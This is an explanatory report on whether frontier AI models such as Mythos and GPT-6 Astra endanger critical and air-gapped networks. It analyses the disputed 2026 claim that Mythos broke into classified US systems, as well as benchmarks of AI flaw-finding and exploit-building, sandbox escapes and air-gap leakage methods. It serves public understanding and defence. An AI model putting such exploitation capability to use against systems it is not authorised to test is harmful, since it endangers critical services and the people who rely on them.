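# Do frontier AI models endanger critical systems, and does isolating a network protect it?

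## Software flaws, exploits and networks cut off from the internet

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now find large numbers of previously unknown software flaws. Much the same software runs on the networks that governments and utilities guard most closely, including networks with no connection to the internet. Whether these networks are also at risk became a public dispute in June 2026, when a US senator said that an AI model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

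The number of software flaws that researchers and companies had publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). They date the surge from April, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own tests of the model turned up thousands of previously unknown flaws, according to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Computer security distinguishes a flaw from an attack that exploits it.

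### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that an attacker could use. Suppose a hotel's booking site puts each guest's bill at a web address ending in the bill's number and doesn't check who opens it. Anyone who changes the number can read another guest's bill. The mistake is a vulnerability even if nobody has used it yet, and it may go unnoticed for years. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also counts weak procedures as vulnerabilities, so letting a receptionist read out bills to any caller would count too.

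An exploit is a method or program that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. For the hotel, it would be a short program that collects every guest's bill. Most software is harder to exploit than the hotel's, and turning a flaw into an exploit takes skilled work. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for the research organisation RAND. After finding a usable flaw, the specialists who built these exploits took a median of 22 days to make a fully working one.

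A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. In the hotel's case, it is a few lines of code that check whether the bill belongs to the logged-in guest. A patch protects only the customers who install it.

A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it. The name refers to the maker having known about the flaw for zero days. Usage varies. Ablon and Bogart apply the word to any flaw without a public patch, while Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on that company's threat research, reserves it for flaws that attackers use before the maker knows of them. The difference matters when AI models search for flaws. If a model finds a flaw and the model's developer tells the software's maker, the flaw is no longer a zero-day in the narrow sense, but every customer remains exposed until the patch arrives.

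Attackers need zero-days mainly against organisations that patch promptly. Against the rest, as Ablon and Bogart point out, they can use old flaws that already have patches. In the RAND data, zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile each year. Both figures date from when people did the searching. Mass discovery by AI should shorten that time, and attackers would lose some of the flaws they have stockpiled.

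### Isolated networks and critical systems

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet or other less trusted networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives a simple example in which two computers are on opposite sides of a room and a person carries a disk across to move data between them. Data can therefore cross an air gap, but by definition only if a person moves it. "Isolated network" is a wider term for any network kept apart from the internet by an air gap or some weaker barrier. Real installations vary a good deal in how strict the separation is.

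A classified network carries a government's secret information and is separate from public networks. An official who uses one might have two computers on the desk, one for ordinary email and one for secret reports, with no cable between them.

A critical system, such as the software that dispatches ambulances, is one whose failure or capture would seriously harm public safety, essential services or national security. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks to such systems, lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance among the typical sectors, and notes that these systems typically have old equipment and a low tolerance for failure. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, partly because operators fear that one change will set off a string of failures. An attacker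 who reaches a system like that may be able to use a flaw that is already known, without needing a zero-day.

Many critical systems contain operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, such as a controller that starts a pump when a water tank runs low. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes building automation and the systems that control who may enter a building in this category.

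Classified and critical systems only partly overlap. A classified network may hold only documents, while the controllers for a town's water pumps are critical but not classified, and may well be reachable from the internet.

### The five steps of an attack

To harm any of these systems by way of a software flaw, an attacker has to do five things:

1. Find a flaw in software that the target uses.
2. Build an exploit that works on the target's version and setup.
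3. Reach the target, that is, get the exploit onto a computer where it can run.
4. Take over what matters inside, which is seldom on the first computer.
5. Stay unnoticed long enough to succeed.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides an attack more finely, into the seven phases of a "kill chain". The attacker studies the target, packages an exploit with a remote-control program, delivers the package, triggers the exploit, installs the program, opens a channel back to an outside server, and only then pursues the real objective. The scheme assumes that the attacker can obtain an exploit, so it has no phase for discovering flaws, which is where AI has made its most visible difference. It also has no separate phase for concealment, because defenders have a chance to catch the intruder in every phase.

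The most important point in the scheme is that an attack succeeds only if every phase works. Hutchins and colleagues write that a brand-new exploit is "but one change in a broader process". They illustrate this with a group that attacks the same organisation three times in seven months. In December the group uses a zero-day against which the defenders have no protection, but they recognise the packaging and block the delivery. In March the group sends the same exploit in new packaging and by a new route, and a defence at another phase stops it.

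An attacker must get every step right within a single attempt, but needs only one of many attempts to work. The need to complete every step is therefore consistent with a security industry saying, repeated by Goldstein, that attackers need to succeed only once and defenders have to succeed every time. The attack trees that Shirey describes can show both. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals, joined by "and" if all of them are necessary or by "or" if any one will do. The five steps are joined by "and", while the different ways of carrying out one step, such as the several people who might bring a file into a building, are joined by "or".

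A little arithmetic shows what follows for AI. Write the chance that one attempt succeeds as

P = *f* × *e* × *r* × *t* × *u*

where the letters stand for finding a flaw, building the exploit, reaching the target, taking over and staying unnoticed, each given that the earlier steps have worked. Take some invented values for an isolated network: 0.1 for finding, 0.2 for building, 0.01 for reaching, and 0.5 each for taking over and staying unnoticed. The attempt succeeds one time in 20,000. Now let an AI model make finding and building certain. The chance rises fiftyfold, to one in 400, and there it stops, since no improvement in the exploit can push it further. For a connected office where reaching the target has a chance of 0.5, the same change brings the attacker to one in eight.

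The risk could be higher than this for two reasons. First, attackers can try again. If each attempt has a one in 400 chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. (Real attempts are not independent, because defenders can learn from each failure.) Second, and more seriously, the steps may not be separate. A model that finds flaws in office software can also look for them in the devices that check files at a network's border, which raises the chance of reaching the target too. Much of the disagreement about isolated networks is about how far AI can raise that chance.

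Figures from 2026 are consistent with the idea that most discovered flaws are never exploited. Greig reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, yet Google's researchers counted only 141 exploited flaws over those eight months. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the share was about 1 percent among flaws discovered by AI. He cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI has so far helped people look for flaws more than exploit them. But the 141 exploited flaws already exceed the 127 for all of 2025. These counts also include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they are least reliable for the case at issue here, in which a capable attacker quietly uses a zero-day against a closed network.

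### An exploit that cannot reach its target

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry has a planning office with 300 computers on an air-gapped network. The staff read reports in a widely used commercial document reader. An attacker buys a copy, sets an AI model to search it for flaws, and a week later has an exploit that takes control of the computer every time someone opens a certain document. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, so there is no patch.

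The attacker now cannot send the document to the planning office, which has no outside email or web access. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the three delivery routes that Lockheed Martin's response team saw most often between 2004 and 2010 were email attachments, websites and USB sticks. Only the USB stick would still work, and somebody would have to carry it in. If nobody does, the exploit never reaches the office and the ministry loses nothing.

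Suppose a contractor does unknowingly bring the document in among some maintenance manuals, and a clerk opens it, which starts the attacker's program. On a connected network, the program would contact an outside server, and a person would steer it from there. In the experience of Hutchins and colleagues, the software of the most capable intruders depends on this kind of manual control. On the isolated network, the program cannot reach that server, so the attacker cannot steer it or even find out that the clerk opened the file. The program has only the instructions that the attacker wrote in advance, for a network the attacker has never seen, and the clerk's account can open the canteen budget but not the war plans.

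The exploit may also fail because the office runs an older version of the reader. But an older version could help the attacker, since it may contain flaws that everyone else patched long ago.

In an insurance office with the same document reader and an internet connection, the same exploit could arrive in an emailed document and let the attacker into the network within hours. A disloyal employee of the ministry might not need an exploit. Shirey calls this an "inside attack", meaning one by somebody who has permission to use a system and uses it in a way the owner did not approve.

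### Theft, sabotage and disruption

How much an air gap hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. A thief wants to copy secrets, a saboteur wants to make the system do the wrong thing or damage the equipment it controls, and a disruptor only wants the system to stop working.

Isolation hinders theft most, because the stolen data must get back out across the gap. In the ministry's case, the program must stay hidden while it finds and gathers the right files, and the data then needs a second crossing, perhaps on a stick carried the other way. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) highlights work by Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, who made offline computers leak data through fan noise, small temperature changes, and a blinking disk light that a drone filmed from outside the window. They even got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that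 blocks radio signals. These experiments show that an air gap does not seal a computer completely, but the methods are of limited use to a thief, who must already control the computer and have a receiver close by.

A program can sabotage an isolated network without sending anything back out, because it can carry its instructions in with it. But the attacker must know beforehand which controller runs which pump, what readings the operators expect to see, and how far a machine can go before it breaks. Without a channel to the outside, nobody can correct a wrong guess once the program is in. The attacker may therefore have to steal plans first, for instance from a supplier whose own network is online. Concealment matters until the damage is done, which may take minutes for a valve or months for a machine that the attacker wants to wear out slowly.

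Disruption requires less of an attacker. A program that erases every disk it can reach needs no connection back to the attacker and little understanding of what the computers are for, and it has to stay hidden only until it starts. The attacker must still get it inside, which remains the hard part on an isolated network. Connected systems also face an easier form of disruption, the denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker sends a service more traffic than it can handle. This requires neither an exploit nor access to the network. It does not work from the internet against an air-gapped network, because there is no connection to carry the traffic.

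## The claim that an AI model broke into classified US systems

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia set off the dispute at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, when he repeated a general's private claim that an AI model had broken into classified US systems. US officials later described an authorised test in which government agencies used Anthropic's model Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own networks. None of them described the model entering a classified network from the internet. It is still not public whether the model took over any systems or only found flaws in them.

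### From the NSA to a Senate hearing

The general was Joshua Rudd. He leads the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's secret networks, and US Cyber Command, the military's digital warfare organisation. The Senate had confirmed him to both jobs only in March, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. Neither he nor the NSA has published what he told Warner. Presumably the testers wrote a long, secret report, Rudd summarised it for Warner, and Warner reduced that summary to one sentence.

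Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he made the remark at an open session of the Banking Committee. The Banking Committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a technology industry association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. None of them represented the NSA or the Pentagon, so none was in a position to confirm or correct the story.

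Warner was discussing the testing of AI models. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks. He said "thank God it was Anthropic" that had built Mythos. He also said the head of the NSA had reported that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that this had taken hours rather than weeks. He then warned against relying on voluntary testing when "a less ethical CEO" might be in charge.

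Warner argued that testing before release should be compulsory, because Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back and let government agencies try it, but nothing obliged the next company to do the same. Nine days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme, under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Warner's case against that scheme did not depend on how the agencies had set up their test, which he did not discuss.

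### How the quotation became a "confirmed breach"

The Economist quoted Warner's sentence on 14 June in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026). The article was about the government's order of 12 June that Anthropic keep foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had complied by switching them off for everyone. The magazine compared this ban with earlier American attempts to restrict encryption, and quoted Warner to show that AI is a far more powerful technology than encryption. It correctly attributed the words to Warner and, through him, to Rudd, but it didn't mention a test, so a reader could easily imagine an ordinary break-in.

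The sentence went viral a week later. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had confirmed nothing. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* states the break-in as fact in its headline, moves Warner's remark to an Intelligence Committee hearing, and narrows "our classified systems" to those of the NSA and Cyber Command. An early news report, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, refers to nearly every classified system that the agencies tried the model on. That could be a small selection, while Warner's wording suggests nearly all classified systems.

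The ban probably helped the story spread, because it came one day after the hearing and seemed to need an explanation. Virtual Uncle argued that the test result explained the ban, but the reported trigger was different. Amazon researchers had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods, and Amazon's chief executive raised this with the Treasury Secretary, according to a Fortune report cited in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The officials who described the test to reporters did not link it to the ban.

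On 21 June Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, responded on X that it would be a mistake to take the sentence literally. The result, he wrote, "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He had quoted Warner to convey how potent the model was, and he now said he should have added caveats. The word "surely" suggests that Joshi was making an informed guess. He had no new facts about the test until a US official contacted him.

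### What the officials said

That official told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to Joshi's post, as relayed in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, the work with Mythos was part of a red-team exercise to check the security of internal networks. In such an exercise, an organisation's own side plays the attacker in an authorised test. Joshi added that Rudd did speak of hours rather than weeks.

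So the official confirmed the speed but disputed something else, and it is unclear what. Warner didn't mention the internet or a hostile outsider in that sentence. He was also arguing about testing at the time, so he may have known that this was a test. The misunderstanding could lie in the words "broke into", in "almost all", or only in how the public was bound to understand them.

A US official, also unnamed, spoke to the Associated Press (AP) on 23 June, and KIRO 7 published the agency's report as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. According to the report, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they can secure their software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but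 the official added that this does not mean it could exploit them in that time.

The official thus confirmed only that the model had found flaws, which is the first step of an attack. But the official said "does not mean" rather than "did not", which leaves open whether the flaws were exploited. The model may have exploited them a few days later, human testers may have done it instead, or nobody may have tried. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) makes the narrower point that the official never said the model had exploited anything that fast.

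The New York Times added that the red teams began inside the classified systems, which is the detail that matters most for an isolated network. Its article, published the same day, was mainly about the NSA's loss of access to the model. The Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* reproduces the Times's statement that Mythos had "impressed and alarmed" the agency's analysts with its skill at finding software weaknesses. Here too the praise is for finding flaws, and of the people whose accounts are public, only Warner spoke of breaking in.

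The accounts agree that this was a test and that something happened within hours. But Joshi's official and the AP's official may be the same person, and the Times may have spoken to that person too, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate witnesses. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the AP. Warner also had a motive, because he needed a striking example for his argument, and an official has good reason to play down weaknesses in secret networks. The speed is the most credible part of the story, since the officials confirmed it even though it did not help them calm people down. Warner's "almost all" is the least credible part, since it comes only from him and no official has repeated it.

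### Four readings of the test

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, and David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, suggested several possibilities that would make the result less startling. The agencies may have tested replicas of their systems, given the model the systems' source code, teamed it with human experts and other tools, or let it start from inside the network. All of these could be true of a single exercise.

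The interpretation that the model was tested on a replica has the least support. Virtual Uncle presents it as the credible interpretation and describes environments built to mirror the classified networks, but gives no source. The other accounts suggest that the test used the real networks. The official Joshi cites spoke of internal networks, and The Next Web describes agencies running Mythos against their own classified environments. Still, red teams sometimes work on a copy to avoid crashing a system people need, and no official has ruled that out. A test on a replica would show that the model can find flaws in the software and its settings, and the real system would share those flaws to the extent that the copy was accurate. It would show much less about the last step, staying unnoticed, because a copy has no staff doing their normal work and possibly no one watching for intruders.

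No report says whether the testers gave the model source code, the text of a program as its programmers wrote it. Doing so would fit with how other members of Project Glasswing used the model, since companies in the programme had it scan their own code for flaws, according to IBTimes UK. It would also fit with the AP's account, in which the official claimed only that the model identified vulnerabilities quickly. An outside attacker often has only the finished program, which is harder to study. If the agencies handed over their code, the test showed what a defender can achieve with full knowledge of a system. An enemy could match that for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but would first have to steal the code for the government's own programs.

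There is better evidence for human help. People run red-team exercises, and the AP's official said that Anthropic and the agencies had worked together. About six Anthropic engineers were also working at the NSA to adapt Mythos for intelligence purposes, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which summarises that newspaper's report of early June. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has said that these engineers took part in the test. But it would be odd if the NSA had left the model to work alone when they were there to help.

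If experts guided the model, the test measured how much it speeds up a skilled team. In an invented example, a team that once needed 120 hours to get through a system's defences now needs six hours, so it works twenty times as fast. We could learn a good deal from such a result about what a foreign intelligence service could do with a similar model, because it has its own experts, but little about what an amateur could do.

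The reports most strongly support the view that the model started inside the networks. The Times reported this directly, and the phrase "internal networks" from Joshi's official also suggests it. We would also expect it because a frontier model needs powerful computers, so to work directly on an air-gapped network it must be installed on machines connected to that network. Otherwise people have to carry information between the model and the network by hand. According to The Next Web, the NSA had authority to use Mythos on classified networks. If the testers used the model there, the agency had already given it the access that an outside attacker finds hardest to get.

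New invented figures in the earlier formula show how much the starting point matters. Suppose the model always finds a flaw and builds an exploit, and once inside the network it takes over what matters in 95 percent of cases. If the testers start it inside and nobody tries to stop it, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, which could fairly be called "almost all". An outside attacker using the same model against the same network must also reach the network, with a chance of 1 percent, and stay unnoticed, with a chance of 50 percent, and so succeeds about once in 210 attempts. A general who gave only the first figure would be telling the truth, but a listener who took it for the chance of an outside attack would overestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

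The remaining reading is the literal one, that the model started on the internet, crossed into one classified network after another and took control. None of the officials' accounts supports this, and two contradict it. The officials could be hiding a worse result, and outsiders can't check. But Warner's own words can also be read less literally.

### What is not public

Nobody outside the government and Anthropic knows which systems the agencies tested. "Our classified systems" could mean the NSA's, the Pentagon's or the whole government's. They could be office networks full of ordinary commercial software, or specialised systems with hardly any. The officials' accounts don't show whether the test included operational technology, such as the controls of a power supply, so the result may not apply to power stations or waterworks.

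It is also uncertain which version of the model the testers used. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using an early version, Mythos Preview, in April. That version is more likely, because Project Glasswing also began with it and the agency had it for about two months before the hearing. But the NSA also had the newer Mythos 5 by June, and Anthropic may have supplied it before the public heard of it. If the testers used Mythos Preview, the result came from an older, weaker model than the one Anthropic had by the time Warner spoke.

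There is no published success rate. If the testers picked ten systems and the model got into nine, "almost all" would be a fair summary of the test but wouldn't tell us much about the hundreds of systems they didn't try. A rate would also need a definition of success, which could be crashing a program, reading a single file that should be off limits, or taking full control of every computer on the network. The hours need a definition too. The testers may have started counting when the red team first sat down, or only after people had spent weeks mapping the network and getting the model ready.

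It is also unknown whether anyone tried to detect the test. In some red-team exercises, the defenders have no warning and try to catch the testers. In others, the two sides cooperate to find as many flaws as possible. A cooperative exercise would not test the last step of an attack. A model that tries thousands of things in an hour might well set off alarms that a patient human intruder would avoid, or it might finish before anyone reacts.

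Tom's Hardware describes sceptics who point to the lack of detail and question Rudd's technical expertise. The missing detail is a good reason to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that the model did badly in the test. A government would keep quiet about holes in its secret networks, and might do so even if it had found few.

### Why the result still struck officials

Even the mildest version of the test contains bad news for the people who run classified networks. An air gap keeps outsiders away, but it does nothing to keep one user of the network out of another user's files. Inner barriers have to do that, like the one that kept the clerk in the ministry's planning office away from the war plans. If a model can find ways past such barriers within hours, then a disloyal employee becomes more dangerous, and so does a program that arrives on a contractor's USB stick, even though the air gap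 itself is as good as before. (Neither would normally have a frontier model running on the network, so both would depend on exploits that somebody had prepared elsewhere.)

Speed also matters because it affects how many systems can be tested. Warner's "weeks" presumably refers to the time a human team would need, and Straight Arrow News reads the remark the same way. An agency that relies on small teams of scarce specialists can test only a few systems a year. With a tool that does the same work in hours, it can test far more, and so can an adversary with a similar tool and access to the systems. The officials who heard the result work for an agency that spies on foreign networks as well as guarding American ones, so they would have seen that this speed helps both attackers and defenders.

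The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web. That makes it easier to believe that Mythos did well in the NSA's test, whatever the conditions were. But more than 100 security experts and company leaders, in a letter against the ban, called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, and if the red teams really did start inside the networks, other models might have produced a similar result, and the result reflected the state of the networks as much as Mythos's ability.

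The government still treated the danger as real. In early August it told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to break into classified American systems or the communications networks that control nuclear weapons, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role in the new testing programme. Warner had used the story to argue for compulsory testing, but the programme was voluntary. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

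## How AI models find flaws and build working exploits

The official who spoke to the AP credited Mythos with finding flaws in the government's systems, but not with exploiting them. Public tests have measured the two skills separately. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could already do both with widely used software such as browsers and operating systems. In September OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had broken through the protections of a browser and an operating system without expert guidance. In all these tests the model had a copy of the software to work on. An attacker can easily get a copy of a commercial document reader, but not of a program that only one ministry uses.

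### Searching a program for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a computer without internet access and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses where it may fail, for instance where the program accepts data from a stranger without checking its length. It then runs the program to test the guess. If the program doesn't fail, the model changes the guess or looks elsewhere. It finishes by reporting either that it found no flaw, or what the flaw is and how to reproduce it.

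The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only lists fixed values gets a 1, while a file that handles data from the internet or checks passwords may get a 5. The researchers then run many copies of the model at once and start each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. Another copy later reads the reports and removes those that are wrong or trivial. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the remaining reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

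Before language models, the main automatic method was fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs to see if any make it crash. Fuzzing works badly when only a very unlikely input causes a failure. For 16 years, FFmpeg, a software library that many video services use, had a flaw that appears only if a single video frame consists of tens of thousands of pieces. Normal videos have a handful per frame, and random changes almost never produce enough to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview found it by reading the code and recognizing that the program would lose count of the pieces.

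The oldest flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls and routers run on it. Anyone who could send network traffic to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it, but not to take it over. The flaw combined a missing check, which seemed harmless on its own, with a second mistake elsewhere in the code. Normal traffic could not reach the second mistake, but the missing check made it reachable.

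The search in OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others findings in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. That is still a small sum for an intelligence service, and many criminal groups could easily afford it.

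### Why a crash is not yet an exploit

A crash proves that an attacker can make a program fail, but not that the attacker can control what it does next. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 20-letter name and uses the memory right after it to record where to continue afterwards. If somebody enters 500 letters, the extra ones overwrite that record, and the program jumps to a meaningless location and crashes. To take control, the attacker would have to replace the record with the location of instructions that do what the attacker wants.

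Modern protections make this much harder. Operating systems shuffle the locations of things in memory, so the attacker needs another flaw that reveals where they are. Browsers also run the code from web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps it away from the rest of the computer. Escaping the sandbox usually takes another flaw, and becoming the computer's administrator may take one more. Attackers therefore often have to chain several flaws together, and if one is missing, the others are nearly useless.

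The Linux results of Carlini and colleagues show how much these protections matter. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, it gained administrator rights in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two, three or four flaws together. These exploits are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine.

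Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system, and within several hours built an exploit that gives complete control of the server to anyone who can reach it. No human helped after the first request. The exploit was fairly simple because the usual protections did not cover that part of the code.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken protections that only make an attacker's work tedious, because a model can do that work quickly. They expect it to have less effect on protections such as randomizing memory locations, which an attacker can't get past without finding another flaw.

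The new model, Mythos Preview, improved far more at building exploits than at finding flaws. When Anthropic earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of flaws in Firefox, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. The researchers left the browser's sandbox out of the test, so none of these exploits alone would have taken over a real Firefox user's computer.

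### The June test on Windows and Firefox

An attacker may not have to discover a flaw, because the patch that fixes it can reveal it. The attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out why. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this. For the Windows tests, they chose 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not recall the answers.

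For each flaw, a model received the program files from before and after the patch, Microsoft's short public description, and an automatic reconstruction of the code, but not Microsoft's source code. It had three attempts on a test machine, with only an ordinary account. An attempt counted as a crash if Windows stopped working, and as a full exploit if the model gained complete control of the system.

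Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and the last came within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200 for all 18. The model also turned eight flaws into full exploits for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, caused crashes with 15 flaws but built no full exploit.

Press reports disagree about how long the eight exploits took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gives 5.7 hours for the slowest, whereas SecurityWeek reports that the model delivered all eight within 18 hours. The Axios figure may refer to the crashes instead, since the last crash came in just under six hours. Even 18 hours is much shorter than the median of 22 days that Ablon and Bogart found for human specialists, although those specialists worked on different flaws.

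Mythos Preview could exploit eight of the 21 flaws, and an attacker needs only one exploit and can choose among the flaws. An attacker who picked five of the 21 at random would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one that the model could exploit. Experts' predictions also gave little protection. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an exploit, but the model caused crashes with 13 of them and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

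All 21 flaws let someone who already has an account on a computer gain more control over it. The test therefore shows that a foothold on a Windows network has become more dangerous, but not that it has become easier to get.

The Firefox part of the test covered 18 patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs in web pages. Here the models could see the changes in the source code. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 14 of the flaws and exploited eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 11 but exploited only two. The test ran the engine on its own instead of the whole browser, so a real attacker would again have needed a way out of the sandbox.

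### How far the models get

Counts of crashes and exploits leave out the steps between the two, which *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides into 16 abilities on five levels. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and Edge, with its normal protections switched on. Each model received the source code and the patch, and had three attempts of up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting. Software checked each ability, for example by hiding a random number in memory and testing whether the exploit could read it.

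This is how many of the 41 flaws five of the models took to each level:

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine | Got past the engine's sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
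| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models publicly available in May failed to get past the sandbox, which is a real barrier as Carlini and colleagues use the term. Mythos Preview got past it in about half the cases, and then nearly always ran its own code. GPT-5.5 ran its own code using one flaw when Lee and Brumley used the model through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, also cost more, averaging $204 per attempt compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

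By September the test was too easy for OpenAI's Astra, which scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI suspected that memory had helped, because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have read about them in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different old one, and used that to get in.

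OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and used them in its exploits. Memory may explain part of the perfect score, but it can't explain the use of these two flaws.

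In a larger test, *ExploitGym* (2026), the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must build a working exploit. The version OpenAI used has 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra solved 42.4 percent. But some of these flaws probably can't be exploited. The test's developers estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in an earlier version let an attacker run code, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the same holds for the version OpenAI used, Astra solved between 61 and 71 percent of the solvable tasks.

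### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only the goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

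The most direct evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system and told it to break into them using unknown flaws. Astra had the source code, the usual research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days in the browser and chain them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

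The result applies well beyond ordinary office use, because computers in control rooms and secret offices run operating systems too. But it covers only two products, a browser and an operating system, while OpenAI's definition refers to many critical systems. It is weaker evidence about the controllers of pumps and turbines, which often run specialised software.

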